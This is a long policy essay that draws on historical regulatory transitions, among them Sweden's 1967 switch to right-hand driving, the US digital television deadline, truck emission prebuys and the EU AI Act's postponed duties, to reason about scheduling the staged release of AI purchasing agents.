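Swedes had argued for more than thirty years about which side of the road to drive on. In a referendum in October 1955, 82.9 percent voted to stay on the left and 15.5 percent to change, according to the government's later bill, Kungl. Maj:t (1963). The bill nevertheless proposed changing sides during 1967, at a cost of about 400 million kronor. It left the exact day open, and the government asked for the power to choose it (Riksdag, 1963). Parliament agreed in May 1963 by almost six to one, according to *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* by Baldwin, an American highway official who saw the results in Stockholm.

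Sweden's neighbours on land drove on the right, and traffic across the border was growing quickly. Officials estimated the cost of switching to the right at 16 million kronor in 1943 and 215 million in 1959, and by 1967 it was over 600 million. Inflation explains some of the increase, but every new car, bus and junction also added to the cost.

Tentative British estimates from the 1960s suggest that giving longer notice lowers the cost of a change, but waiting to give it raises the cost. In July 1963 the transport minister told Parliament that switching Britain to driving on the right, which never happened, might cost £200 million with five years' warning, £100 million with ten or £35 million with fifteen (Hansard, 1963). Less than four years later, the estimate for ten years' warning had risen to about £350 million (Hansard, 1967). Confining agents would probably also become more expensive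 with each year of delay, as more firms build their work around unconfined agents.

The Swedish government ran the project through a six-member commission and paid for nearly all of it with a special tax on vehicles. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so owners had to pay directly only for new headlamps. Buses were harder to adapt because their doors would open on the wrong side after the change. By the day of the change, operators had rebuilt about 3,500 buses and bought about 4,000 new ones. Of the new buses, 2,520 were designed only for driving on the right, and operators could not have used them if the change had been postponed late.

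Sweden put much of its new road system in place before it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs, often under covers. They painted new white road markings beside the old yellow ones, and drivers followed the yellow markings until the switch and the white ones afterwards. Most places stopped traffic for only five hours.

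The commission had considered letting drivers practise, but in simulations, people who switched from left to right and back made more mistakes than people who had never switched. A trial region would have caused the same confusion at its borders, so Sweden had to change everywhere at once. Agents don't all have to change at once, since one can trade in a test market while its competitors stay outside.

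The change also needed little enforcement, because drivers gained nothing by cheating. After 5 a.m., anyone who stayed on the left would meet oncoming traffic. Under confinement, however, firms could profit from cheating. In the hypothetical game of ten firms, each earned €4 million more by opening early, whatever the others did. Sweden's success therefore shows that a government can prepare a whole country for a date, but it is weak evidence about whether firms would obey one that costs them money.

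Baldwin reports that fatal accidents were well below the seasonal average in the first two months and that total accidents were about average, although more cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first weeks. The authorities had also lowered speed limits, and said they would decide how long to keep them low based on accident experience. By the end of October they had raised the general rural limit from 70 to 80 km/h. They had switched the side of the road on a fixed date but adjusted speed limits based on evidence. A release schedule for agents could work similarly, with a market opening to them on a fixed day but spending caps staying low until the complaints data came in.

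### Why American television and railways ran late

In the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, Congress required television stations to end analogue broadcasts by 31 December 2006. But a station could apply to continue if 15 percent or more of the households in its market could not yet receive digital television. This evidence gate greatly weakened the deadline, because viewers had little reason to buy new equipment while analogue broadcasts continued, and the broadcasts could continue until enough viewers had bought it.

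Congress removed the gate in a law signed in February 2006 and set a firm date of 17 February 2009. It also funded coupons, up to two per household, that each took $40 off the price of a converter box for an old set. In early 2008 the government raised about $19 billion by auctioning frequencies that the analogue stations would vacate, which gave telephone companies a large financial interest in the date.

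The coupon programme hit its spending limit in early January 2009. Unused coupons counted against the limit until they expired, so the programme had to stop issuing coupons and put new applicants on a waiting list while much of its money was unspent. That month Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, estimated that 6.5 million households were completely unready. Barack Obama's incoming administration asked for a delay, and Congress moved the date to 12 June. Obama signed the change six days before the old deadline.

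More than a third of full-power stations had switched off analogue by 17 February anyway, and the rest followed by 12 June. Nielsen still counted about 2.8 million unready households, but Congress did not extend the date again. Low-power stations, which had no date in the original plan, continued broadcasting in analogue until 2021.

The American plan differed from Sweden's mainly in that it needed millions of households to request a coupon, buy a box and connect it, whereas Sweden's authorities changed the roads themselves. The last delay was short because most of those households had already done this and the buyers of the frequencies were waiting for them.

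The technology for positive train control was not ready, which was a more basic problem. Congress ordered the system in October 2008, a month after a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. American railways run on one another's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with everyone else's. The railways also needed radio frequencies and thousands of new antennas. As the 2015 deadline approached, they warned that they would halt passenger trains and shipments of some dangerous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave them three more years, and up to two beyond that if they met interim targets. The system covered every required line by the end of 2020.

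During that delay, in December 2017, a passenger train in Washington State took a curve far too fast and derailed, killing three people. Positive train control prevents this kind of accident. But in 2015 Congress could have enforced its deadline only by letting part of the rail network shut down. A regulator would face the same choice if it tried to confine agents again after hospitals and warehouses had come to depend on them.

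### Dates that officials or companies abandoned

In 1990, California's Air Resources Board required the seven largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they sold in the state in 1998 free of exhaust emissions, rising to 10 percent by 2003. The board was counting on better batteries, which didn't arrive in time. In 1996 it dropped the quotas for the years before 2003 in return for promises from the carmakers, including a limited number of demonstration cars. After carmakers sued, it weakened the 2003 quota too.

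Google announced in January 2020 that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. It proposed replacements, but advertisers doubted they would work as well, and Britain's competition authority investigated whether they would strengthen Google's position in advertising. Google postponed the removal three times and abandoned the plan in July 2024. The company had made the promise itself, so it could withdraw it without a vote by any legislature. An AI developer could change its own timetable for confining its agents just as easily.

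The EU adopted its car rule as binding law in 2023, but set the date twelve years away and scheduled a review for 2026. Carmakers and several governments asked for changes, and the Commission proposed some before the review was due. A long notice period gives companies time to prepare, but it also spans several elections, so opponents get repeated chances to change the rule.

The transition to IPv6 had no set date. Engineers published the first specification in December 1995, and each network could adopt it whenever it liked. The old and new addresses are incompatible, so early adopters had to keep running both. Meanwhile, routers that let many devices share one old address made the address shortage bearable. No authority could switch off the old system for the whole internet, as Sweden had done with driving on the left. A common date might have sped up the transition, but without anyone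 to enforce it, it probably would not have held, just as Google's did not.

### What research on phase-outs can show

*Phase-out*, by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, reviewed 870 papers from 1970 to 2021. About half of the papers described the policies involved, and most of these policies relied on state power, such as bans, standards and treaties. Voluntary agreements often filled gaps where regulation was weak or missing.

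The review doesn't give a success rate either. It counts papers, and some of the phase-outs those papers discuss never became policy. The search also left out phase-outs with no environmental purpose, so it would have missed television and train control. Trencher and colleagues conclude that researchers know little about which policy instruments work better than others.

They did find several studies in which the nuclear, fossil fuel, farm chemical and vehicle industries had delayed, weakened or derailed a phase-out. Rules aimed at a single industry often met concentrated, well-organised opposition, which fits the Californian case. This matters for AI because a handful of companies build the most capable agents, which may make inspection easier but also lobbying stronger.

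Kerr and Winskel (2021), in *Energy technology phase-out*, looked for lessons that could help Scotland replace gas and oil heating. Some governments had made smart electricity and gas meters compulsory, but relaxed their plans or made the meters voluntary after the public objected. Households saw little benefit and worried about their data. Several countries also delayed or abandoned plans to close nuclear power stations as the wider effects became clear.

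Keeping to a fast timetable can also do harm. Kerr and Winskel report that Japan's sudden halt to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices and contributed to a rise in winter deaths.

For heating, they suggest long notice and occasional large steps rather than many small changes. That makes sense for boilers, which owners keep for many years. It is poor advice for agents, because developers replace AI models every few months and a large step can multiply the possible damage, as the purchasing agent's move to a regional market did.

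Kerr and Winskel's warnings about analogies are more useful here than their advice on timing. People who want to heat British homes with hydrogen often point out that Britain converted millions of appliances from town gas, made mostly from coal, to natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s. The engineering is similar, but the reasons the public accepted that change do not apply to hydrogen. Natural gas was abundant, less toxic and much richer in energy than town gas, and the industry was under central control. Hydrogen would not heat homes any better than natural gas does, and many separate companies would have to cooperate.

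Another study they cite listed 28 features of a country that could affect whether an energy policy would work elsewhere, but had enough data to assess only 12 of them fully. Kerr and Winskel (2022), in *Have we been here before?*, add that analogies of this kind tend to be partial and anecdotal, so they can mislead. The nine transitions are also only a partial analogy for releasing agents, because leaded petrol was the same substance in 2000 as in 1998, when the EU set the date, whereas an agent may have gained new abilities between the announcement and its release.

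### The AI Act's postponed duties

A starting date in AI law has already slipped. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with different starting dates for its parts. Its first bans and its duties for general-purpose models started on time, but its duties for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, did not. These duties apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

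The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the two original dates. The delay to the American television transition also came six days before the original date.

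The official reasons were the late arrival of technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what compliance required, which would have raised their costs. As with positive train control, lawmakers had set a date for using something that did not yet exist, though here the missing part was mostly documents.

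The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested a more flexible schedule. The duties would start a transition period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and a final date would apply in any case. This would have combined an evidence gate with a deadline, although the gate depended on whether officials were ready, not on whether the AI systems were safe. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the law's final adoption. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they don't make anyone write standards faster, and the EU could find itself in the same position in late 2027.

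The delay also lets more systems escape the duties. Under the AI Act's grandfathering rule, a developer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Developers of stand-alone systems therefore have sixteen extra months to qualify for the exemption. The exemption may matter less for agents than for lifts, because a developer that never updated its agent would soon lose customers.

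The same law added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That was only about four months after the law came into force. Companies could comply without waiting for a European standard, and few politicians wanted to defend these systems.

### Why release dates would face different pressure

Nearly all of these dates mark the start of a restriction, so delay helps sellers of the restricted product. Refiners could keep earning money from leaded petrol for as long as the ban was delayed. Developers of high-risk AI likewise avoid the cost of the AI Act's duties until those duties apply. The people such rules protect are usually more numerous and less organised, so lobbying tends to push the dates later.

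A release date gives a developer permission to sell its agent to the wider market, so delay costs the developer money and lobbying would tend to push the date earlier. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer takes a 1 percent commission. If the regional market's 400,000 users spent their full combined allowance of €800 million a month, opening that market a year early would earn the developer €96 million. If the early opening cost each user €300 in bad orders, users would lose €120 million in total. The developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any users would do so over €300.

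The many phase-outs that missed their dates are therefore weak evidence that agents would stay confined too long. European telephone service is a closer comparison, because its date was set for letting new companies in. The EU set 1 January 1998 for full competition and allowed a few countries more time. Ireland could have waited until 2000, but opened its market in December 1998.

A permission can also be delayed if somebody powerful stands to lose by it. An EU law of 2002 aimed to open postal services to full competition in 2009, but a later law moved this to the end of 2010, or the end of 2012 for eleven countries. National postal companies stood to lose their remaining monopolies, and several governments wanted to protect them. For purchasing agents, the opposition might come from a large online shop that earns money from advertisements the agents would ignore. A developer that had already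 reached the regional market might also want later dates for its rivals.

By contrast, the CFC treaty's restrictions moved earlier once producers had substitutes to sell. Lobbying can push a date earlier or later, depending on who gains from delay. Knowing whether a rule phases something out or permits it is useful for making only a first guess about who gains.

Unfinished work can also delay a date, as lobbying can. It delayed the AI Act's duties, positive train control, and the American drone rules, even though the drone rules would have given companies more freedom. Developers also had an interest in delaying the AI Act's duties, but under a release schedule they would want to start while regulators would want more time for tests.

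Which of them prevailed would depend heavily on what would happen by law if nobody acted. If each stage opened only when the regulator signed an order, late tests would delay the release, as late rules delayed the drones. If the stages opened automatically, the purchasing agent would enter the regional market on 1 January 2029 even if nobody had finished testing it.

An automatic release would also make it riskier to rely on last-minute delays. The delays to the American television transition and the AI Act both required new laws, which took effect with less than a week to spare. The House of Representatives rejected the television delay in its first vote, in January 2009. If it had rejected the delay again, some households would have lost their picture until they bought a converter. If a legislature failed to pass a similar delay for agents, untested agents would be released. A schedule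 with automatic dates should therefore let the regulator postpone a stage without a legislative vote, at least for a few months.

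## What do firms and users do between the announcement and the date?

An announced date changes behaviour before any rule applies. Suppose a truck will cost €10,000 more once a new emission standard starts, and replacing an old truck a year ahead of plan costs its owner €6,000. An owner who is certain of the date saves €4,000 by buying early, but one who sees only a 50 percent chance that the standard will start on time expects to lose €1,000 by doing so, and waits. Buying early makes financial sense only if the owner puts the chance above 60 percent, so the same announcement can lead some owners to buy early and others to wait.

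Companies that will have to obey the rule can also invest in complying or lobby against it. KIBV (2026), a statement by a German association of AI companies, quotes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources" on complying with the EU's AI Act without, in its view, improving its product. The association also noted that several amendments then under discussion matched its requests. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties that July, companies that had prepared early had paid for work they didn't yet need, and they will probably start later next time.

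### Truck buyers and emission standards

The best measurements of early buying come from American trucks, because a new emission standard applies only to new trucks, usually raises their price and starts on a known day. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied diesel standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had planned for 2004 and then brought forward. Using American and Canadian data from 1992 to 2003, they found that heavy truck production rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the new date. They acknowledge that some buyers may have been reacting to other uncertainties.

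Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied the stricter truck standards of 2007. They predicted monthly sales of the heaviest trucks from the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season, then compared the predictions with actual sales from 1991 to 2015. Sales were several thousand trucks a month above the prediction just before the standards took effect, and about as far below it just afterwards. This suggests that the standards mostly led buyers to purchase trucks earlier rather than to buy more of them.

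Early buying can raise or lower total pollution. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins' model, it pushes the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road sooner, but the trucks that replace them meet only the old standard and will run for years.

Estimates of the total for 2007 vary widely. Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in *2007 Truck Market* that analysts put early purchases at around 55,000 trucks. NADA, the American dealers' association, cites a survey that found 104,077 extra trucks in 2005 and 2006, followed by a shortfall of 149,272. The recession that began in December 2007 may explain part of the later fall.

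Others doubt that early buying matters much. A study by the consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks and found no sign that four rounds of engine rules had caused swings in manufacturing employment. But employment can stay level while sales jump, because factories can use overtime and dealers can build up stock. Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* points out that four earlier studies disagree about the size and timing of early buying, and that industry paid for two of them. The other side also had an interest. A press release quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking offered the ERM study as help to "counter the truck makers' spin". The sales figures around 2007 still seem hard to explain without some early buying, though its size is uncertain.

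In 2026 American truck buyers rushed to order ahead of a new emissions rule, then held off within a few months. The rule's stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, were due to start with 2027 models. In July the EPA proposed keeping the limits but loosening requirements that manufacturers blamed for higher costs (Lockridge, 2026, *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty*). *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (Fisher, 2026) reported that early buying could not grow further that summer because manufacturers had sold their remaining production slots for the year. By early November, *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reported that fleets that wanted trucks were holding back because they didn't know what a 2027 model would cost.

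Truck orders then rebounded in November, although the rule was still unclear. *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon* (De Lombaerde, 2026) attributed the rebound to strong freight rates and pent-up demand. Tariffs had also raised prices, so we can't tell from these months how much the rule alone mattered. We can see that factory capacity limits a rush to buy trucks, but a rush to release agents would have almost no such limit.

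### Coal and light bulbs

Sellers, like buyers, can rush to act before the date. A mine owner who expects a law to reduce future demand for coal has a reason to sell more of it now, even at a lower price. If enough owners do this, a law meant to cut pollution could increase it before taking effect. Economists call this the green paradox.

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, tested the idea on the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations, starting in 1995. In theory, owners of high-sulphur coal had the most to lose and should have rushed hardest to sell before the program started. Using records of coal deliveries to power stations, the economists found strong evidence that prices fell between the announcement and the start, and some indication that power stations burned more coal,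 but no evidence of a shift to coal with more sulphur. They concluded that the mechanism may have been at work but that market conditions and other regulations prevented the paradox.

Postponing the date can make the problem worse. In models of this kind, owners sell more while they wait for the first date and increase sales again when the government postpones it, so total sales can end up higher than if it had announced the later date at the start.

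Shoppers can also stockpile goods that keep. The EU withdrew incandescent light bulbs in steps, starting with 100-watt bulbs in September 2009, and some Germans stocked up beforehand. Shops could also sell the stock they already had. Users can't stockpile an agent that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. But they can download an open model before the date and keep it for as long as they like.

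### Why carmakers acted years before 2035

Firms can also act early in ways the government wants. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann (2024), in *Dead End Ahead*, interviewed 28 people about the EU's 2035 limit on carbon emissions from new cars, including managers at nine established carmakers. Most of these companies had invested in electric cars before the law but were still arguing internally about how far to go, and the date largely ended the argument. One manager said that colleagues at a headquarters outside Europe had ignored forecasts but accepted a regulation.

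The date also helped carmakers decide what to stop doing. A car model usually sells for six to eight years, so a company that wanted a full run from its last new petrol model had to launch it between 2027 and 2029. After that, it could move money from engine development to batteries. Each carmaker knew that its rivals faced the same limit in Europe, so committing to one technology was less risky. Suppliers, trade unions and investors could plan for the same year.

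The interviews suggest several reasons why managers believed the date would not change. It was set in binding law, large fines backed the emission limits, and interim targets forced companies to start early. Investors also began asking each company how it would make the change. But some managers doubted that there would be enough charging stations or raw materials, and others noticed that the law scheduled a review for 2026.

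Doubt about the date affected how companies adapted more than whether they adapted. The doubters kept factories and designs that could produce both electric and petrol cars, and one manager compared the extra expense to an insurance premium. This flexibility became more valuable in December 2025, when the Commission proposed a weaker target. Companies that had believed the original date most firmly had the least flexibility. Companies will learn to hedge if a government often changes its dates.

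Interviews are better evidence of how a ban works than of how large its effect is. Managers may credit a law for decisions they had already made, or overlook its influence on decisions it did change. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann had no comparison group of carmakers without a ban. Several companies said the law had only confirmed their plans. Carmakers that sold many cars outside Europe also kept investing in engines.

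Announcing release dates for AI agents well in advance would probably help slower-moving businesses most. A developer that replaces its model every few months gains little from knowing what the rules will be in 2031. But a shop may need a year to build a secure way for agents to place orders, and an insurer may want several years of claims before it sets a price. If they believe the date will hold, they can start this work before the agents arrive.

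### Grandfathering and the AI Act

Lawmakers often exempt products that are already in use, because people bought them lawfully and changing them can be expensive. The exemption also reduces opposition to the new rule. But it gives firms a reason to get products to market before the rule takes effect, since those products can remain exempt afterwards.

The AI Act treats systems already on the market in several ways. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant article, *Article 111*, shows the amended wording beside the original.

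| Type of AI system or model | On the market before | What the law then requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | Nothing new until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a product such as a lift | 2 August 2028 | Nothing new until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Either date above, depending on the type | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
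| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on its output by 2 December 2026 |
| System that the Act bans | Any date | No exemption once the ban applies |

The high-risk exemption gives firms the strongest reason to hurry, because one early sale exempts every later copy of the same design. The 2030 deadline for public authorities limits the advantage of selling early, and a four-month extension like the one for generated content removes most of it.

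An exemption that ends when the design changes can also discourage improvements. Under the American Clean Air Act, old coal power stations escaped stricter limits until their owners made major changes, so the owners had a reason to keep patching up old equipment. A developer might similarly put off a safety improvement to its agent, or describe it as minor. According to the European Union's explanation, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but the article itself refers to significant changes. It is therefore unclear whether a new underlying model would end the exemption.

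Grandfathering is harder to justify for agents than for trucks. The owner of an old truck would have to replace the engine to meet a new standard, whereas a developer can update every copy of an online agent overnight. The better reason to exempt an agent is that customers may depend on it by then, and suddenly withdrawing it would harm them.

### A worked case: two years' notice

In another invented case, a regulator announces in January 2027 that from 1 January 2029 every new purchasing agent must spend 12 months in a closed trial before going on sale. A developer expects to finish its agent on the day the rule starts. The trial would cost €2 million, and the agent would go on sale on 1 January 2030 and earn €1 million a month.

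The developer could instead release a rough version on 1 October 2028, which would cost €3 million in refunds and repairs. The table compares that choice with waiting.

| Effect on the developer | Agents already on sale are exempt | No exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Extra months of earnings | 15 months: +€15 million | 3 months: +€3 million |
| Trial avoided | +€2 million | €0 |
| Refunds and repairs | −€3 million | −€3 million |
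| Gain from releasing early | +€14 million | €0 |

With the exemption, the developer would rush even if the rough version also cost shops and customers €20 million that the developer never had to repay. Each extra month of compulsory confinement adds €1 million to the gain from rushing, so a stricter rule increases the reward for avoiding it. Without the exemption, the developer would have to withdraw the agent on 1 January 2029 and put it through the trial. Rushing would then only break even, and angry customers could easily turn that into a loss.

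### Ways to reduce the rush

Shorter notice leaves less time to rush. If the regulator announced the rule in early September 2028 and started it two weeks later, the rough version would not be ready in time. But the regulator would have only two weeks to build the closed market, and shops would have no chance to prepare. Surprise is also difficult in a democracy. Lütkehaus and Hoppmann found that some carmakers changed their plans before the EU's final vote because they had followed the law's negotiations.

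Removing the exemption eliminates the gain from a rushed release but hurts existing users. A workshop that had used a reliable agent since 2026 would lose it for a year. The regulator could give existing agents four extra months, but if any agent on sale by the starting date qualified, a rushed release would again be worth €4 million. Limiting the extension to agents already on sale on the day of the announcement would remove that reward, though firms with good political contacts might still release early.

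An interim cap allows early release but limits its scale. Suppose an untested agent may serve only enough customers to earn €100,000 a month until it passes the trial. Over 15 months the developer would earn €1.5 million, less than the €3 million it would spend on refunds and repairs, so it would wait. The cap would also restrict good agents, and the regulator would have to enforce it before the main rule began. A cap announced well in advance could also cause a small rush to release agents before it took effect.

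Tradable allowances limit the total number of orders instead of each developer's share. The Acid Rain Program issued a fixed number of allowances, each for one ton of sulphur dioxide, and power stations could sell them or save them for later. A regulator could auction permission for a million orders a month by untested agents. The total would stay the same however many developers rushed, and those that valued early access most would pay for it. But a rich company could buy up allowances to keep rivals out, and an order for screws would count the same as an order for dangerous chemicals. Orders would also be harder to count than sulphur dioxide, which power stations could measure in their chimneys, because agents may look like human shoppers.

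Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend removing the sudden jump in cost by phasing in a standard or giving credit for early compliance. Credits can make the date less important. In 2016 a truck manufacturer said the credits in new greenhouse gas rules left it without a firm date to meet (Lockridge 2016, *Will New GHG Emissions Prompt a Pre-Buy?*). Those rules also made trucks cheaper to run, so some buyers had a reason to wait for the newer models.

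For the purchasing agent, the regulator could count any time spent in the closed market before 2029 towards the 12 months. If the developer put its rough version there on 1 October 2028, mistakes would not lead to refunds, and the finished agent could go on sale three months sooner, which would be worth an extra €3 million. A public release would still be worth €11 million more than this if the exemption stayed, but would only break even without it, so the credit works only if the exemption is removed. The regulator would also have to build the closed market before the rule took effect and let the developer improve the agent during the trial without losing its credit.

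The later dates in a release schedule would cause a different rush, because developers would gain nothing by launching before a market opened to them but could prepare for months and all launch on the first morning. Customers might put off buying simpler tools until then, as some truck buyers waited for better models. If the regulator raised the spending caps a little each month after the opening, fewer orders would arrive before anyone had seen how the agents behaved together.

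## How fast would agents spread, and what does that imply for a schedule?

A regulator that announces in 2027 what agents may do in 2031 has to guess how many people will want an agent by then. If agents spread slowly, a stage may end before anyone has learned much from it, but if adoption is fast, a faulty agent may have hundreds of thousands of users before the next scheduled date. Forecasters usually make such guesses with a diffusion model, an equation for the share of possible users who have adopted a technology by a given time.

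### The Bass and logistic curves

The best-known diffusion model dates from 1969 and bears the name of Frank Bass, an American marketing researcher. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) surveys the many versions that followed. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so that 1 − F is the share still to come. Bass assumed that people adopt for two reasons. Some decide without looking at anyone else, at a steady rate p. Others copy people who already have the product, so their rate, qF, grows with the number of adopters. Anyone who has not yet adopted therefore does so at a rate of p + qF a year. Multiplying this rate by the share who have not adopted gives the growth of the whole market:

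dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Researchers call p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. Suppose that 1,000 workshops will eventually use a purchasing agent, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 a year. At the start, 10 workshops sign up a year. Once 200 have an agent, the yearly rate for each of the other 800 is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11, or 88 sign-ups a year in total. Growth peaks near the halfway point, at about 130 a year, and then slows because fewer workshops remain without an agent.

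Solving the equation from a start of zero gives the time at which any share F has adopted:

t = ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] / (p + q)

For half the market, the fraction inside the square brackets is 0.26 / 0.005 = 52. Its natural logarithm is 3.95, and dividing that by 0.51 gives about 7.7 years. The formula gives 3.7 years for 10 percent of the market and 12 years for 90 percent. Only 3.4 percent have adopted after two years, so a product on course to take the whole market can look like a failure at that point.

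The logistic curve leaves out p, so all growth comes from imitation: dF/dt = kF(1 − F). It needs a few initial adopters, because otherwise there is nobody to imitate. On this curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a constant factor, e^k, each year. The ratio is 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, so it must grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/k years. With k = 0.5, that is 8.8 years.

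Both curves assume that nobody stops using the product, that its price and quality don't affect the rate, and that the number of eventual adopters (the ceiling) is fixed. They also count adopters rather than activity. That works for refrigerators, since few households want more than one or two, but a company that adopts agents might run one agent or a thousand.

### Timetables for driverless lanes

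Traffic engineers have already combined a diffusion model with a schedule. In *Optimal deployment of autonomous vehicle lanes with endogenous market penetration*, Chen, He, Zhang and Yin (2016) asked when and where a region should reserve lanes for driverless cars. A reserved lane is only partly a separate domain, because ordinary cars must stay out of it but driverless cars may also use the other lanes.

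For each period, the model calculates the traffic on every road, given the lanes open at that time. Ordinary cars can use only ordinary lanes, driverless cars can use any lane, and all drivers change routes until nobody can gain by switching. The model then calculates how much owners of driverless cars benefit from the reserved lanes. More people buy driverless cars when this benefit is larger, and a diffusion equation converts the benefit into the next period's share of driverless cars. That share, together with any new lanes, determines the next period's traffic. The planner chooses the dates, roads and numbers of lanes that minimize the total cost to society.

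Chen and colleagues tried the model on a network based on south Florida. In a simpler, invented case, a planner waits until year 10 to introduce most of the reserved lanes, expecting driverless cars to make up 26 percent of traffic by then.

Waiting could help because reserving a lane for driverless cars crowds the other lanes less once more cars are driverless. On a three-lane road where 10 percent of cars are driverless, reserving one lane puts the other 90 percent into two lanes, so each carries 35 percent more cars. At 26 percent driverless, the increase is only 11 percent.

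But the right moment depends heavily on the diffusion curve. If driverless cars followed the Bass curve above, they would reach 26 percent in less than six years, and most of the planner's lanes would open more than four years late.

Other studies have also found that a reserved lane can open too early, but they put the threshold in different places. *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving* (Gutesa, 2020) simulated two New Jersey roads with traffic lights. In lighter traffic, a reserved lane was worth opening once automated vehicles made up somewhere between 10 and 30 percent of traffic (the paper gives both figures). In heavy congestion, it was worth opening only from 60 percent, and even then the gain was marginal. The right opening dates for two roads could therefore be years apart, even with the same cars.

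A reserved lane can also stop being useful as driverless cars spread. Dong, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Placement of dedicated lanes for autonomous vehicles*, modelled a circular city and found that a reserved lane speeds up traffic only at a moderate share of driverless cars. In the long run, owners of driverless cars also move outwards and other drivers move towards the centre, so the best reserved lane is shorter than it would be if nobody moved.

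Yu, Shepherd and Gao (2026), in *Dedicated Autonomous Vehicle Lane Measure for Development of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran scenarios for Yizhuang, a Beijing district with a driverless test zone. Reserved lanes raised the share of driverless cars, but the gains in speed shrank as that share grew. At first the reserved lane was underused and the ordinary lanes were too full, and later the reverse was true, so they also tested a more flexible arrangement. A boundary that moves only on dates set years ahead would have trouble keeping up with such a shift in traffic.

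The largest estimated gain comes from *Network-Wide Deployment of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Dedicated Lanes* (2025), a Ningbo University study that models travellers choosing between driverless and ordinary cars by journey time. Its preferred layout cut total travel time and emissions by about 31 percent on a standard test network. However, the model sends every car along the route that is best for the whole network, which real drivers don't do, and it assumes that all driverless cars are electric. It also lets travellers switch as soon as journey times change, so it can help planners decide where to put lanes but not when to open them.

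These results apply to agents only where confinement uses up something scarce. A shop can add computing capacity for agents without taking any from its human customers, so opening a software domain early doesn't crowd anyone out the way a reserved lane does. Staff are scarcer, and an inspector watching a nearly empty agent market can't watch a busy one. A shop that trains people to handle agents' orders also loses money if few arrive. Sellers in the purchasing trial would each get about 100 agent orders a month, which many might not think worth the trouble.

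### Stability control and the slow turnover of cars

A government can also require adoption. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car from spinning, first appeared in America on 1995 models, and manufacturers fitted it to about 29 percent of light vehicles for model year 2006. In April 2007, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) made it compulsory in stages. Each manufacturer had to install the system in 55 percent of the light vehicles it built in the year from September 2008, 75 percent the next year, 95 percent the year after, and all of them from September 2011.

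NHTSA had first proposed 30, 60 and 90 percent. It raised these percentages after reading public comments and six manufacturers' production plans, which showed that the industry could move faster. Even without a rule, manufacturers intended to reach 71 percent by model year 2011. The agency also made the steps easier to meet. Manufacturers that got ahead could use credits in later years of the phase-in, but not to avoid the final date. Those selling fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year in the United States could ignore the intermediate steps, and the standard warning lights and switches could wait until 2011.

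The rule worked for new vehicles. By model year 2013, stability control was standard on all of them except very large pickups that the rule did not yet cover. But NHTSA expected the full benefit, 5,300 to 9,600 lives saved a year, only once every light vehicle on the road had the system, and that is taking much longer. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) found that stability control was available, as standard or as an option, on 80 percent of registered vehicles in 2023. It predicted 95 percent in 2034, 39 years after the technology's introduction and 23 years after the last step of the phase-in.

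Old cars cause most of this delay. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) divided some 240 million registered vehicles by about 10 million new ones a year, and concluded that even a feature fitted to every new car from the first day would need at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet. Turnover is also hard to predict. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported an earlier forecast from the same institute that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95 percent of the fleet, or until about 2029. The forecast date is now five years later, although the law did not change. New registrations fell by 22 percent in 2020, and owners have been keeping cars longer, which probably explains part of the difference.

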